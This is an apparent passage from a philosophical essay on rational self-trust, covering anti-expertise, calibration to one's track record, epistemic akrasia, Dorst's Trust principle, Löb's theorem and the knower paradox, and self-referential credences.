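An anti-expert is someone whose beliefs on a matter tend to be the opposite of the truth. In the simplest case, which Roy Sorensen defined, a person is an anti-expert about a claim if she believes it and it is false, or doesn't believe it and it is true. You can think this about someone else without difficulty. Suppose you believe that a rock is volcanic and your neighbour believes it isn't. If you are right, she is an anti-expert about the rock.

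You cannot consistently think you are an anti-expert about whether the rock is volcanic if you know what you believe. If you believe that it is volcanic and know that you do, you would be an anti-expert only if it were not volcanic, which you deny. If you don't believe that it is volcanic and know that you don't, you would be an anti-expert only if it were volcanic, so accepting that you are one would commit you to a claim you don't believe.

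A milder suspicion causes the same trouble. You are badly wrong about q if your credence in it is above 0.99 when q is false or below 0.01 when q is true. Suppose your credence in q is above 0.99, you are certain that it is, and your credence that you are badly wrong about q is above 0.05. Because you are certain that your credence in q is above 0.99, your credence that you are badly wrong must equal your credence that q is false. Coherence requires that to be below 0.01, so your credence that you are badly wrong cannot be above 0.05.

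Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, proved limits on how mistaken people can think they are about a whole subject. They measured accuracy by the Brier score. Roughly, a limit arises because a reasoner who is certain that her credence in a claim is p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. Anyone can get exactly 0.25 by announcing 0.5 for every claim. So she may think that her opinions are no better than announcing 0.5 every time, but not that they are worse.

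Egan and Elga distinguished an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. A compass whose needle spins at random is useless, but one that always points south is as good as a normal compass if you know about the fault. Suppose a geologist, Professor X, reviews Professor Z's record and finds that Z is an anti-expert, someone whose opinions about geology are very inaccurate. She then discovers that she is Professor Z. Egan and Elga say she should change her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. She can then coherently say that she used to be one.

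Roush objected that this leaves the revision without a reason. The geologist has no reason to change her present beliefs if she thinks only that her earlier self was an anti-expert. Thinking that her present self is one would give her a reason but make her incoherent. She could also stay coherent by ignoring the evidence. Egan and Elga also discussed a teacher whose memory is getting worse and who believes that a certain student is called Sarah. They calculated that hearing someone call the student Kate should affect him more if he has already allowed for his bad memory. For example, suppose he is 20 times as likely to hear this if her name is not Sarah. His credence in "Sarah" would then fall from 0.99 to about 0.83, but if he had already lowered it to 0.90 because of his bad memory, it would fall to about 0.31. Roush objected that the calculation does not explain why the evidence about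 his memory should move him from 0.99 to 0.90.

Egan and Elga give a partial answer when they write that the geologist's past errors are evidence that her present views are wrong. If someone whose opinions were mostly false thought a rock was volcanic, then the rock is probably not volcanic, even if that person was the geologist herself. She can therefore treat her earlier opinion as evidence about the rock. But she then needs a rule for how far to revise her view, and their advice to stop being an anti-expert doesn't provide one.

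Other critics deny that thinking oneself an anti-expert is always irrational. Bommarito (2010) argued in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that it can make real people more rational. Christensen accepted that being coherent, knowing one's own credences and having a low opinion of them are in tension. But he pointed out that Egan and Elga's proof assumes a reasoner who is certain of her own credences, and he thinks no rational reasoner should be certain of them.

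There are also cases where revision doesn't help. Earl Conee imagined a neurologist with strong evidence that a device on her head makes her believe her brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't. Whatever she believes, she has reason to believe the opposite. Conee thought she should suspend judgement, even though she can infer from her own lack of belief that her brain is in that state. Sorensen thought she should refuse to believe that the device works, however strong the evidence. In *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Raleigh replied with a case that doesn't depend on evidence about a device. It uses the thought "I am not in this total state of mind", where "this" refers to a state that includes believing that very thought. If you believe it, it is false. If you don't, you are not in the state it describes, so it would have been true. You can work this out by thinking alone, so Sorensen's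 solution isn't available.

### Treating oneself as an instrument

In *Second Guessing*, Roush proposed a rule for how much evidence about our own reliability should change our credences. We trust a thermometer only as far as we think it reliable, and she suggested treating our credences the same way. In her example, a witness to a murder has credence 0.95 that John is the killer, because she saw his face. The witness then learns that psychologists have found that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. If witnesses like her are right 70% of the time when they have credence 0.95, her credence should become 0.70.

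Let Pr stand for objective probability, such as the frequency with which something happens in the long run. The rule is

P(q | P(q) = x and Pr(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

Roush derived this rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires a reasoner's credence in a claim to be y on the supposition that its objective probability is y. If the witness's credence that John did it is 0.95, and the objective probability that he did it when she has that credence is 0.70, then the objective probability seems to be 0.70. The Principal Principle then requires her credence to be 0.70 too. If such witnesses were underconfident, the same rule would make her more confident.

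Suppose a reasoner that wants to be accurate learns, correctly, that claims of the kind it is judging come true 70% of the time when it believes them. It then has a reason to give those claims credence 0.70, since that credence has the lowest average Brier penalty.

Roush also argued that her account makes it coherent to doubt oneself. The laws of probability constrain how a person's credences relate to each other, but they don't require those credences to match what she thinks the objective probabilities are. So a witness can have credence 0.95 that John did it and think the objective probability is 0.70 without being incoherent, although she violates the Principal Principle. But she must be at least slightly uncertain what her credence is, or a contradiction returns.

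This solution works only if the doubt is brief, because the rule doesn't let anyone keep a credence while continuing to distrust it. Suppose the witness already accepts the rule, so that her credence that John did it is 0.70 on the supposition that her own credence is 0.95 and that such witnesses are right 70% of the time. Before she learns about the psychologists' findings, she can give them little credence and coherently have credence 0.95 in John's guilt. If she then becomes almost certain of both suppositions but stays at 0.95, she is incoherent for the same reason as the man in London. She can avoid this by moving to 0.70 as soon as she learns about the findings. The rule therefore provides the reason for revision that Roush found missing in Egan and Elga's advice.

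The witness needs a record of how often such judgements are right. Psychologists have measured how often people are right at each level of confidence, and the results vary with the person, the profession and the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own figures for a particular matter, so people have to estimate them and give the estimate only as much weight as the evidence supports. The record must also rest on evidence independent of the judgements it tests. A doctor can compare her night-time diagnoses with later laboratory results, but she would learn nothing about their accuracy by counting a diagnosis as correct whenever she felt sure of it.

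The rule seems to start a regress. Once the witness has moved to 0.70, she can ask how often she is right when her credence is 0.70, move again and ask again. Roush replied that each question has to be answered from a different track record. After moving from 0.95 to 0.70, the witness needs to know how often people are right when they have made that same correction, and there are fewer such cases. There would be fewer still for the next correction. The evidence soon runs out, often after a single correction, and she should then stop until she learns something new. Roush thought that people who can't stop second-guessing themselves think they are asking the same question each time, and so don't notice that they have no evidence for an answer.

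This explains why stopping is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the final credence is reliable. The witness also has to rely on her own judgement to decide which past cases are relevant to hers.

It is also unclear how much reasoning well should affect one's final credence. Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz considered two people, Anton and Ana, who look at the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that q is true, and Ana mistakenly concludes that it is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. On the simplest version of the calibration idea, Anton should have credence 0.6 in q and Ana should have credence 0.6 in not-q, so Anton gains nothing from being right about the evidence. Sliwa and Horowitz proposed that both should have credence 0.6 in q, because the evidence favours q. Roush objected that Ana can't follow this advice, since she doesn't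 know that she has misread the evidence. The disagreement is partly about what "rational" means. Sliwa and Horowitz's rule describes what an ideal judge of the evidence would believe, while Roush's is about what Ana should do with the opinion she has.

### Believing what one thinks it irrational to believe

Someone might respond to higher-order evidence by admitting that a belief is probably unjustified and keeping it anyway. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for weakness of will. In Horowitz's example, a detective named Sam studies the evidence about a jewel theft until late at night and concludes that Lucy is the thief. His reliable partner, Alex, tells Sam that he almost always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. Sam now thinks that the evidence probably doesn't support Lucy's guilt, but he remains confident that she did it.

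One of the serious arguments that akrasia can be rational is that a requirement to believe what the evidence supports still applies to someone who has been told she isn't meeting it. If Sam had read the evidence correctly, it would still support Lucy's guilt, whatever Alex said. Alex's report would also support the claim that Sam misread it. If Sam respected each piece of evidence separately, he would believe both that Lucy is guilty and that he misread the evidence.

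But Sam would have trouble explaining his success. If he is right that Lucy is guilty but the evidence doesn't support it, he must have been lucky. He might even conclude that his tiredness was fortunate, since it led him to a truth he would have missed with a fresh mind. If he did this on many cases, he could count the times he had been "right" and infer that working late does him no harm. As in the petrol gauge case, he would be using his own conclusions to check his reliability. So Sam should lose confidence in Lucy's guilt, but it doesn't follow that every mismatch between a belief and an opinion about its rationality is a mistake.

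### Being rational without being certain of it

If a reasoner should follow her evidence, she should presumably adopt whatever credence an ideal reasoner would have in her position. Adam Elga called one version of this Rational Reflection. Let R be a possible set of credences. Supposing that R is the ideal set for her evidence, her credence in any claim q should be the one in R:

P(q | R is ideal) = R(q).

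This lets a doctor doubt her own credence coherently, because the ideal credences may differ from hers. But it also implies that an ideal reasoner must be certain that it is ideal. If q is the claim that R is ideal, the left side is 1, so R must give credence 1 to q. This is unwelcome because a reasoner needs evidence about whether it is ideal, and that evidence might be misleading, as it was for Amelia.

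In *Evidence*, Dorst calls a reasoner modest if it is uncertain what its evidence warrants and therefore whether it is rational. Such a reasoner can still be immodest in Lewis's separate sense, expecting its own credence to be more accurate than any other specific number. Dorst argues that evidence must sometimes make us modest but must also remain a guide to what we should believe. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) raise the same problem about deferring to experts, who may be uncertain whether they deserve it. Principles like Rational Reflection become inconsistent when such uncertainty is allowed.

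Elga's repair was to compare the reasoner's credence with what the ideal reasoner would think if she also learned that she was ideal:

P(q | R is ideal) = R(q | R is ideal).

The repaired principle allows modesty but is too weak. Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.1 in rain whenever it is going to rain and 0.9 whenever it isn't, and put her credences in place of the ideal ones. If we suppose that her credence in rain is 0.1, we should conclude that it will rain, and she would agree if she made the same supposition. Likewise, if we suppose that her credence is 0.9, we and she would both conclude that it will stay dry. So the principle lets us defer to her, even though she always gives the higher credence to the wrong outcome.

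Dorst's proposal, which he calls Trust, replaces equality with a minimum. Supposing that the ideal credence in a claim is at least t, one's own credence in it should be at least t:

P(q | the ideal credence in q is at least t) ≥ t.

An earlier version of *Evidence* states the idea as "What the evidence supports is likely to be true." The rain expert fails this test because, if we suppose that her credence in rain is at least 0.9, our credence in rain should be 0.

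A reasoner can satisfy Trust and still be modest. Suppose the ideal credence in an embolism, a blocked blood vessel, is 0.8 if the patient has one and 0.4 otherwise, because an embolism leaves subtle signs in a scan. The doctor knows this and has the ideal credence of 0.8, but she isn't certain that she has read the scan correctly. Since 0.8 is ideal only if there is an embolism, her credence that 0.8 is ideal is also 0.8, and supposing that it is ideal, she should be certain of an embolism. This violates Rational Reflection, which requires her credence on that supposition to be exactly 0.8, but satisfies Trust, which requires it to be at least 0.8.

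Her estimate of the ideal credence is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, which is lower than her own credence of 0.8. So she thinks she is, on average, a little too confident, but she is still right not to change her credence. This is a mild form of akrasia, and it doesn't seem absurd in the way Sam's does. She can't correct her credence by adopting the average, because the ideal credence is high exactly when there is an embolism.

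Dorst and colleagues generalise Trust from single claims to estimates of any quantity. They show that a person trusts an expert in this stronger sense exactly when she would rather base any decision on the expert's opinions than on her own. This is also equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than her own.

Trusting an expert in this sense doesn't require copying her. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who is better than we are but slightly overconfident at 75%: when she announces 75%, our best estimate is 70%. Suppose that she announces either 75% or 95%, equally often, and that it rains on 70% and 100% of those days, respectively. Without her forecasts, we would put the chance of rain at 85%. If a ticket that pays $1 when it rains cost 80 cents, we would buy it every day and gain an average of 5 cents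 a day. Alice would buy it only when she announces 95%, so letting her decide would gain us an average of 10 cents. If the ticket cost 72 cents, both Alice and we would buy it every day and gain an average of 13 cents, but we could gain 14 cents by hearing her forecast and buying only when she announces 95%.

The principle also fills a gap in the argument for looking at more evidence, which assumed that the forecaster would interpret her barometer correctly. If she expected to end up with the rain expert's credences after looking, she would expect a penalty of 0.81 and should not look. The statistician I.J. Good gave the classic argument that free evidence makes beliefs more accurate and decisions better. The earlier version of *Evidence* treats puzzles about higher-order evidence as cases where this fails, and uses Trust to identify when it holds. A reasoner who trusts her future informed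 credences in the stronger sense never expects to do worse by looking at the evidence.

Trust concerns the credence the evidence supports, which may differ from a tired doctor's credence. She can be confident that whatever her scans support is likely to be true and still misread them. To find out how reliable her reading is after 36 hours awake, she needs her record on other nights or the opinion of someone well rested.

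## The view that no consistent reasoner can certify itself

The third position is that no consistent reasoner can certify itself if it can describe its own proofs. To certify itself, it would have to prove that whatever it can prove is true. This is impossible, on this view, even for an ideal theorem prover that never misapplies a rule and has unlimited time and memory.

For a single sentence P, the claim to be proved is □P → P, or "if P is provable, then P". If a system is sound, every claim of this form is true, but the system may not be able to prove it. Logicians learned which of these claims a system can prove through a puzzle Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that the system proves H ↔ □H. H is true if it is provable and false if it isn't, and neither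 option looks contradictory.

Martin Löb showed in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that H, a sentence equivalent to the statement that H is provable (□H), is indeed provable. His argument used only one half of the equivalence, □H → H, and a referee pointed out that it therefore works for any sentence. Löb's theorem is that a system which proves □P → P also proves P. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable, then it is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

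### The proof

The proof uses three facts about provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb stated them in this form, simplifying conditions that David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had introduced in 1939.

- First condition: if the system proves A, it proves □A.
- Second condition: the system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Third condition: the system proves □A → □□A.

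The first condition holds because the system can check any proof it has. The second means the system can prove that whenever it proves "if A, then B" and also proves A, it proves B. The third means the system can prove that it meets the first condition.

Suppose the system proves □P → P. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", so the system proves L ↔ (□L → P). It can then prove each of these lines:

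1. L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 3 by the second condition again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. □L → □P, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from line 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from line 7 and the other half of the equivalence.
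9. □L, from line 8 by the first condition.
10. P, from lines 7 and 9.

The first six lines hold for any P. Only line 7 uses the assumption that the system is right about P, which lets the system infer P from "P is provable".

Löb noted, again at the referee's suggestion, that the same reasoning gives a paradox in ordinary language. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is made of cheese." Suppose it is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so the moon is made of cheese. This shows that if the sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and the moon is made of cheese. One can "prove" anything this way, without using the word "not". Arithmetic avoids the paradox because L is about provability, not truth. From the provability of L, the system can infer only that P is provable, and it needs □P → P to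 infer P.

Gödel's second theorem follows in one step. Let P be 0 = 1. The system refutes 0 = 1, so □P → P is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1.

Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, and add ¬P as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in Peano arithmetic. But adding ¬P causes a contradiction only if Peano arithmetic proves P, so the enlarged system in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so Peano arithmetic proves P.

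The theorem applies to any notion of provability that meets the three conditions, so Rosser's modified notion, with which a system can prove its own "consistency", must violate one of them. For the ordinary notion, Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that a simple logic yields every general law about □ that Peano arithmetic can prove, as long as the law uses only □ and words like "not" and "if". The principles of this logic include the second condition and Löb's theorem. So no other law of this form would allow Peano arithmetic to certify itself.

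### A reasoner that believes in itself

Raymond Smullyan observed in *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986) that we can restate all this with "believes" in place of "proves". The reasoner must believe whatever follows from her beliefs, notice each belief she has, and be aware that she does both.

Suppose such a reasoner, Ruth, has an exam tomorrow. She thinks confidence helps, and so believes that if she believes she will pass, she will. A friend gives her a card with the sentence "If Ruth ever believes this sentence, she will pass." Ruth works out what would happen if she believed it. She would notice that she believed it, and from these two beliefs she would infer that she will pass. Then, because confidence helps, she would pass. Ruth therefore concludes that if she ever believes the sentence, she will pass. This is the sentence on the card, so she now believes it. She notices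 that she does and concludes that she will pass.

This may do no harm, because Ruth's belief makes itself true if confidence helps enough. But suppose she considers herself a perfect judge of the weather, so she believes that if she believes it will rain, it will rain. A second card will then lead her to believe it will rain without looking at the sky. If she trusts herself equally about dry weather, a third card will lead her to believe it will stay dry. The friend isn't needed, because the diagonal lemma provides a suitable sentence for any reasoner that can describe itself well enough. If Ruth trusted all her beliefs in this way, she would end up believing everything.

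If Ruth believes that she is consistent, she becomes inconsistent. She rejects 0 = 1, so believing that she will never believe it amounts to believing that if she believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By the same steps, she comes to believe 0 = 1, even if she was consistent before she believed in her own consistency.

Smullyan called a reasoner modest if it believes "if I believe P, then P" only for those P that it already believes. (Dorst uses the word differently, for reasoners that are uncertain what their evidence warrants.) Löb's theorem implies that Ruth must be modest in Smullyan's sense or become inconsistent. Actual people are not in her position, since they don't draw out the consequences of their beliefs nearly as far as she does, and someone who calls herself a good judge of the weather usually means only that she is right most of the time.

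### The knower paradox

In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed that the principle "whatever I know is true" can lead to a paradox. The principle seems harmless because knowledge, unlike belief, cannot be false. Grim (1988), in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, sets out the paradox with three assumptions: that whatever is known is true, that this first assumption is itself known, and that whatever follows from something known is also known.

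Let N be a sentence equivalent to "N is not known", and suppose that N is known. By the first assumption, whatever is known is true, so N is true and therefore not known. This contradiction shows that N is not known, which is what N states. We have therefore proved N using only arithmetic and the first assumption. By the second assumption, the first is known, and by the third, its consequence N is known too. So N is both known and not known.

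If "known" means "provable in Peano arithmetic" and Peano arithmetic is sound, the first and third assumptions hold, because what it proves is true and what follows from its theorems is also a theorem. The second fails, because Peano arithmetic can't prove in general that what it proves is true. So the rule that what is known is true can hold for a reasoner without contradiction, which arises only when the reasoner also knows the rule.

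Grim noted that real people fail the third assumption, since he himself did not know every consequence of what he knew. But he thought the problem remained, because the argument shows that even an ideal knower who meets the assumptions is impossible. If "known" means "known by an omniscient God", all three assumptions seem undeniable, and Grim concluded that omniscience is incoherent. The assumptions seem just as undeniable when "true" replaces "known", and *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* describes Kaplan and Montague's result as a generalisation of Tarski's theorem.

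### What each escape gives up

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, checked the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists most often use to describe ideal reasoners, and found that the usual ones become contradictory once the reasoner can consider sentences like the one on Ruth's card. In the most popular logic of knowledge, S5, whatever a reasoner knows is true, and whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. The second principle is implausible for people, since someone who wrongly thinks she knows where her keys are doesn't know that she doesn't know. Together the two principles imply that a reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it, which is the third of Löb's conditions. The standard logic of belief assumes instead that a reasoner's beliefs are consistent and that it is aware of them, and it too becomes contradictory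 once the reasoner can consider such sentences.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to exclude sentences that refer to themselves from the reasoner's language. Ahrenbach objects that people can obviously think about sentences such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2". He adds that game theorists already rely on self-reference when they use common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists often define this with a sentence that amounts to "P, and everybody knows this sentence".

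A less drastic version of this escape treats "Ruth knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence as "not" does, rather than as a property of the sentence's number. The diagonal lemma applies only to properties, so the paradox doesn't arise. But Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self Reference II*, argued that this advantage disappears if the operator's language has the same means of self-reference. Another suggestion is that people know propositions, the claims that sentences express, rather than the sentences themselves. Grim replied that a language able to state which proposition each sentence expresses will have a sentence equivalent to "the proposition this sentence expresses is not known", so the paradox returns.

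The second escape is to give up the general rule, as Peano arithmetic does. The reasoner can then describe itself fully and be aware of all its beliefs, but it endorses only the particular beliefs it has. Ahrenbach rejects this for knowledge because he thinks it would mean that people could know falsehoods, contrary to the whole history of Western philosophy. That is true in the logics he considers, where a reasoner knows every axiom, so the only way to keep it from knowing the rule is to drop the rule. But it seems better to say that the rule is true and that the reasoner does not know it in full generality. A hierarchy of knowledge restores some of this generality. Second-level knowledge can be about first-level knowledge but not about itself, and so on upwards. At each level, a reasoner can then know that everything it knows at the level below is true, though it never has one rule that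 covers all its knowledge.

Ahrenbach chooses the third escape, which gives up awareness of one's rules and beliefs. His reasoner may believe P without believing that it believes P, which blocks line 5 of Löb's proof. In one of his two logics, he replaces awareness with the weaker principle that a reasoner never believes P while also believing that it doesn't know P. This excludes something like the state of the detective Sam, who remained confident of a conclusion he thought his evidence didn't support.

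Ahrenbach's proposal deals with Löb's theorem but not with the knower paradox. Kaplan and Montague's argument assumes only that what is known is true, that this is itself known, and that knowledge extends to consequences. It doesn't assume that a reasoner who knows something knows that she knows it. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep all three assumptions, so they are contradictory if they allow the sentence N, and Ahrenbach has argued that a realistic reasoner must be able to consider such sentences. The argument doesn't affect the part of his logics that deals with belief, because beliefs can be false. But a reasoner that can describe itself and knows whatever follows from what it knows has to give up knowing the general rule that what it knows is true, whether or not it is aware of its own knowledge.

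### Trusting a part of oneself

Japaridze and de Jongh (1998) point out that formal systems do better when they reason about restricted areas. One reason is that a system can define truth for sentences of bounded complexity. A finite calculation can settle the simplest sentences of arithmetic, such as "some number below 100 divides 91". Sentences one level up have "some number" or "every number" in front of a condition of this kind, and each further alternation between "some" and "every" adds a level. A sentence of the form "some number has property F" is true if F holds of at least one number, and the claim that F holds of a particular number belongs to the level below. So the truth definition for each level can be built from the one for the level below. Arithmetic therefore has the same kind of partial truth definitions that Levy found for set theory, and the formula gets longer with each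 level.

These formulas let Peano arithmetic certify any finite part of itself. Take its first thousand axioms in some fixed order. Their complexity has a maximum, so a single truth formula applies to all of them, and Peano arithmetic can use it to prove that they are true. With some care over the intermediate sentences, it can also prove that logical steps lead only from truths to truths, and therefore that the thousand axioms are consistent. For any sentence P, it can prove "if P follows from the first thousand axioms, then P". The same works for the first million axioms or any other finite number.

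Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so a system is consistent if every initial part of its list of axioms is consistent. For each n, Peano arithmetic proves that its first n axioms are consistent, with a separate proof each time. But it cannot prove the single statement that the first n axioms are consistent for every n, because that would prove its own consistency.

### Adding one's own consistency as an axiom

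A reasoner that uses Peano arithmetic probably thinks that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and it can add this as an axiom. Call the original system S₀ and the new one S₁. S₁ proves the consistency of S₀ but not its own, so the reasoner can add the consistency of S₁ as another axiom and move to S₂. It can then combine the axioms of all the finite stages into one system. That system also cannot prove its own consistency, so the reasoner can continue through the infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. Alan Turing studied such progressions in 1939, and Solomon Feferman took them much further in 1962.

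The reasoner can't take all the steps at once. The diagonal lemma does provide an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic together with that same axiom is consistent, but the resulting system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. At every stage of a progression that works, the reasoner has a guarantee of consistency only for the earlier systems.

Turing showed that if a sentence of the form "every number has property F" is true, and a calculation can check F for each number, then some system just beyond the finite stages of these progressions proves it. Feferman replaced the consistency axioms with stronger ones and reached every truth of arithmetic. These results don't give a reasoner a way around Gödel's first theorem, because an infinite stage can be described in many ways, and the system's axioms depend on the description. Turing tailored the description to the sentence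 in question, and a reasoner would already have to know that the sentence is true to recognise that the description is correct. So it could not use the progression to find out which sentences are true.

The first step of a progression already requires more than consistency. The theory T from earlier, which is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, is consistent. If a reasoner that accepts T adds the true statement that T is consistent, it can derive that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts T's false axiom. Adding a system's consistency statement is safe if the system is sound, but the reasoner has no proof that it is.

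### How much of the truth a reasoner could accept

We can also ask how far a reasoner's internal truth could match the truth if it did not have to prove that it matched. Cantone, Omodeo and Savino (2026), in *Recursive Self-Identification at the Σ1/Π1 Boundary*, considered a reasoner that accepts sentences by a mechanical procedure and accepts only true ones. They asked for which classes of sentences it could accept every truth in the class. The answer is that this is possible exactly when a machine could list all the truths of that class. (They assume that a machine can tell which sentences belong to the class.)

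Existential sentences, which state that some number passes a check, meet this condition. An example is "Some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". If it is true, a machine that tries 4, 6, 8 and so on will eventually reach such a number and can then accept the sentence. Universal sentences, such as Goldbach's conjecture, do not meet the condition, because no number of successful checks can settle them. Cantone and colleagues prove this by using "accepted" in place of "provable" in Gödel's argument, which produces a true universal sentence that the reasoner does not accept. More complex classes of either kind also fail to meet the condition.

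Cantone and colleagues say that this reorganises known theorems without strengthening any of them, and they show that the failure for universal sentences is equivalent to a version of Gödel's first theorem. The limit applies to a single procedure that has to cover a whole class. A class containing only the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent meets their condition easily, since a machine can just accept that one sentence. The limit also leaves open whether every truth of arithmetic has some convincing argument, perhaps a different kind for each, and Gödel himself treated that as a separate question.

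Even where internal truth and truth coincide, the reasoner may be unable to prove that they do. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the existential sentences it proves are exactly the true ones. To prove this about itself, it would have to prove that it never proves a false existential sentence, such as "some number is both 0 and 1". It would then be proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

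### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

According to Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the statements of its own soundness that would "increase massively our confidence in it". A good objection is that an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be as worthless as the word of Reid's man who vouches for his own honesty. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so anyone who found such a proof should stop using the system. On this view, Gödel's and Löb's theorems did not take away any grounds for confidence that people had.

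The objection is right about the reasons people have for trusting Peano arithmetic. Its axioms seem plainly true of the whole numbers, mathematicians have used it for more than a century without finding a contradiction, and Gentzen proved its consistency by other means. None of these is a proof within Peano arithmetic, so the theorems don't affect them. In *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) writes that belief in a system's consistency must be justified from outside it. That is correct for formal proofs, but an outside system isn't necessarily safer. The argument that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth needs a notion of truth for all of arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic lacks. A system that adds this notion and uses it to make the argument is stronger than Peano arithmetic, so anyone who doubts Peano arithmetic has at least as much reason to doubt that system.

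Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of all of mathematics using only its simplest and least doubtful part. Such a proof would have reassured someone who trusted simple calculations with whole numbers but was suspicious of infinite sets. The second theorem rules it out, because if a system can't prove its own consistency, no part of that system can prove it either. So the theorem ruled out a justification that people had hoped for but never had.

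A reasoner also can't endorse its own methods in general, which matters even if it doesn't doubt them. Suppose a mathematician remembers that she proved a lemma last year but has forgotten how. She will still use the lemma, because she proved it. Now suppose a reasoner in Peano arithmetic has a reliable record that it once proved P. The record gives it □P, but to get P it also needs □P → P, which by Löb's theorem it can prove only if it can prove P. If the record is right, the reasoner can prove P, but it may have to search for the proof again. If the record also showed that the proof used only the first thousand axioms, the reasoner could infer P without finding the proof again, since it can prove that whatever follows from those axioms is true.

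The reasoner has no such record for proofs it hasn't found yet. It may want to decide today to act on whatever it proves tomorrow, or to leave a problem to a successor that uses the same rules, without knowing what the proofs will be or how many axioms they will need. To do either, it needs the general claim that whatever its rules prove is true. That claim wouldn't persuade anyone who doubted the rules, but even a reasoner that relies on them every day, and accepts each theorem as it comes, can't prove it. The reasoner can add the claim about its present rules as a new axiom, but then the same problem arises for the larger set of rules. Or it can give the claim a high credence without proving it.

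## The view that self-trust survives in degrees of belief

The fourth position is that a reasoner can trust itself to a degree, by giving high credence to claims about itself that it cannot prove. But credences have their own liar paradox. Let C be the sentence "My credence in this sentence is below ½." By the diagonal lemma, such a sentence exists for any reasoner whose language can describe its own credences.

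The sentence C states that a certain ideal reasoner's credence in C is below ½. She has unlimited computing power and coherent credences, knows what C states, and always knows exactly what her credences are. If her credence in C is below ½, she is certain that C is true, so her credence should be 1. If her credence is ½ or more, she is certain that C is false, so her credence should be 0. She therefore can't have any credence in C while remaining coherent and knowing exactly what that credence is.

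### Whether to give up coherence

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that rationality may require incoherence in such cases. Adding the Brier penalties for a reasoner's credences in C and in its negation shows why. If her credence x in C is below ½, C is true and the penalty for x is (1 − x)². If x is above ½, C is false and the penalty is x². Both penalties are more than 0.25. The lowest penalty is exactly 0.25, at x = ½, where C is also false. The best credence in its negation is then 1, which has no penalty. The most accurate pair of credences is therefore ½ in C and 1 in its negation, with a total penalty of 0.25. A coherent reasoner with ½ in each has a total penalty of 0.5.

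This argument is weaker than it looks. The usual accuracy arguments for coherence hold the facts fixed and compare credences in them, but here the reasoner's choice of credence changes the facts. She is certain that C is false and would normally lower her credence in it to 0, but she refrains only because doing so would make C true. It is at least doubtful that keeping a credence for this reason counts as responding to evidence about C.

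### Giving up exact self-knowledge

The other option is to keep coherence and weaken self-knowledge. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, adapted Saul Kripke's method for truth, which builds up the true sentences in stages and leaves liar sentences without a truth value. On her account, it may be settled only that the credence in a troublesome sentence is at least 0 and at most 1. She also argued that principles about credences should use the word "true". The principle of self-knowledge would then be that if it is true that a reasoner's credence is at least x, the reasoner is certain of this. This principle requires nothing where truth is unsettled. The drawback is that the reasoner has no definite opinion about some sentences she understands.

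*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) keeps ordinary logic and a definite credence for every sentence. "Typefree" means that credences may apply to sentences about those same credences. The basic system contains the laws of probability and a rule that whenever the system proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has credence 1. It does not assume that whatever has credence 1 is true, because adding that assumption to the rule would bring back the knower paradox.

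The system is consistent, but adding the axiom that a reasoner who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it makes it inconsistent. So does adding the same-time reflection principle, which many philosophers thought undeniable. The proof uses the sentence Z, "My credence in this sentence is below 1."

If the reasoner gives any positive credence to having credence 1 in Z, then by the reflection principle her credence in Z, conditional on having credence 1 in it, should be 1. But Z is false if she has credence 1 in it, so she must give credence 0 to having credence 1 in Z. That is the same as giving credence 0 to Z being false, so the system has proved that her credence in Z is 1. By the system's rule she must be certain of this, which contradicts the credence of 0 she has already given it.

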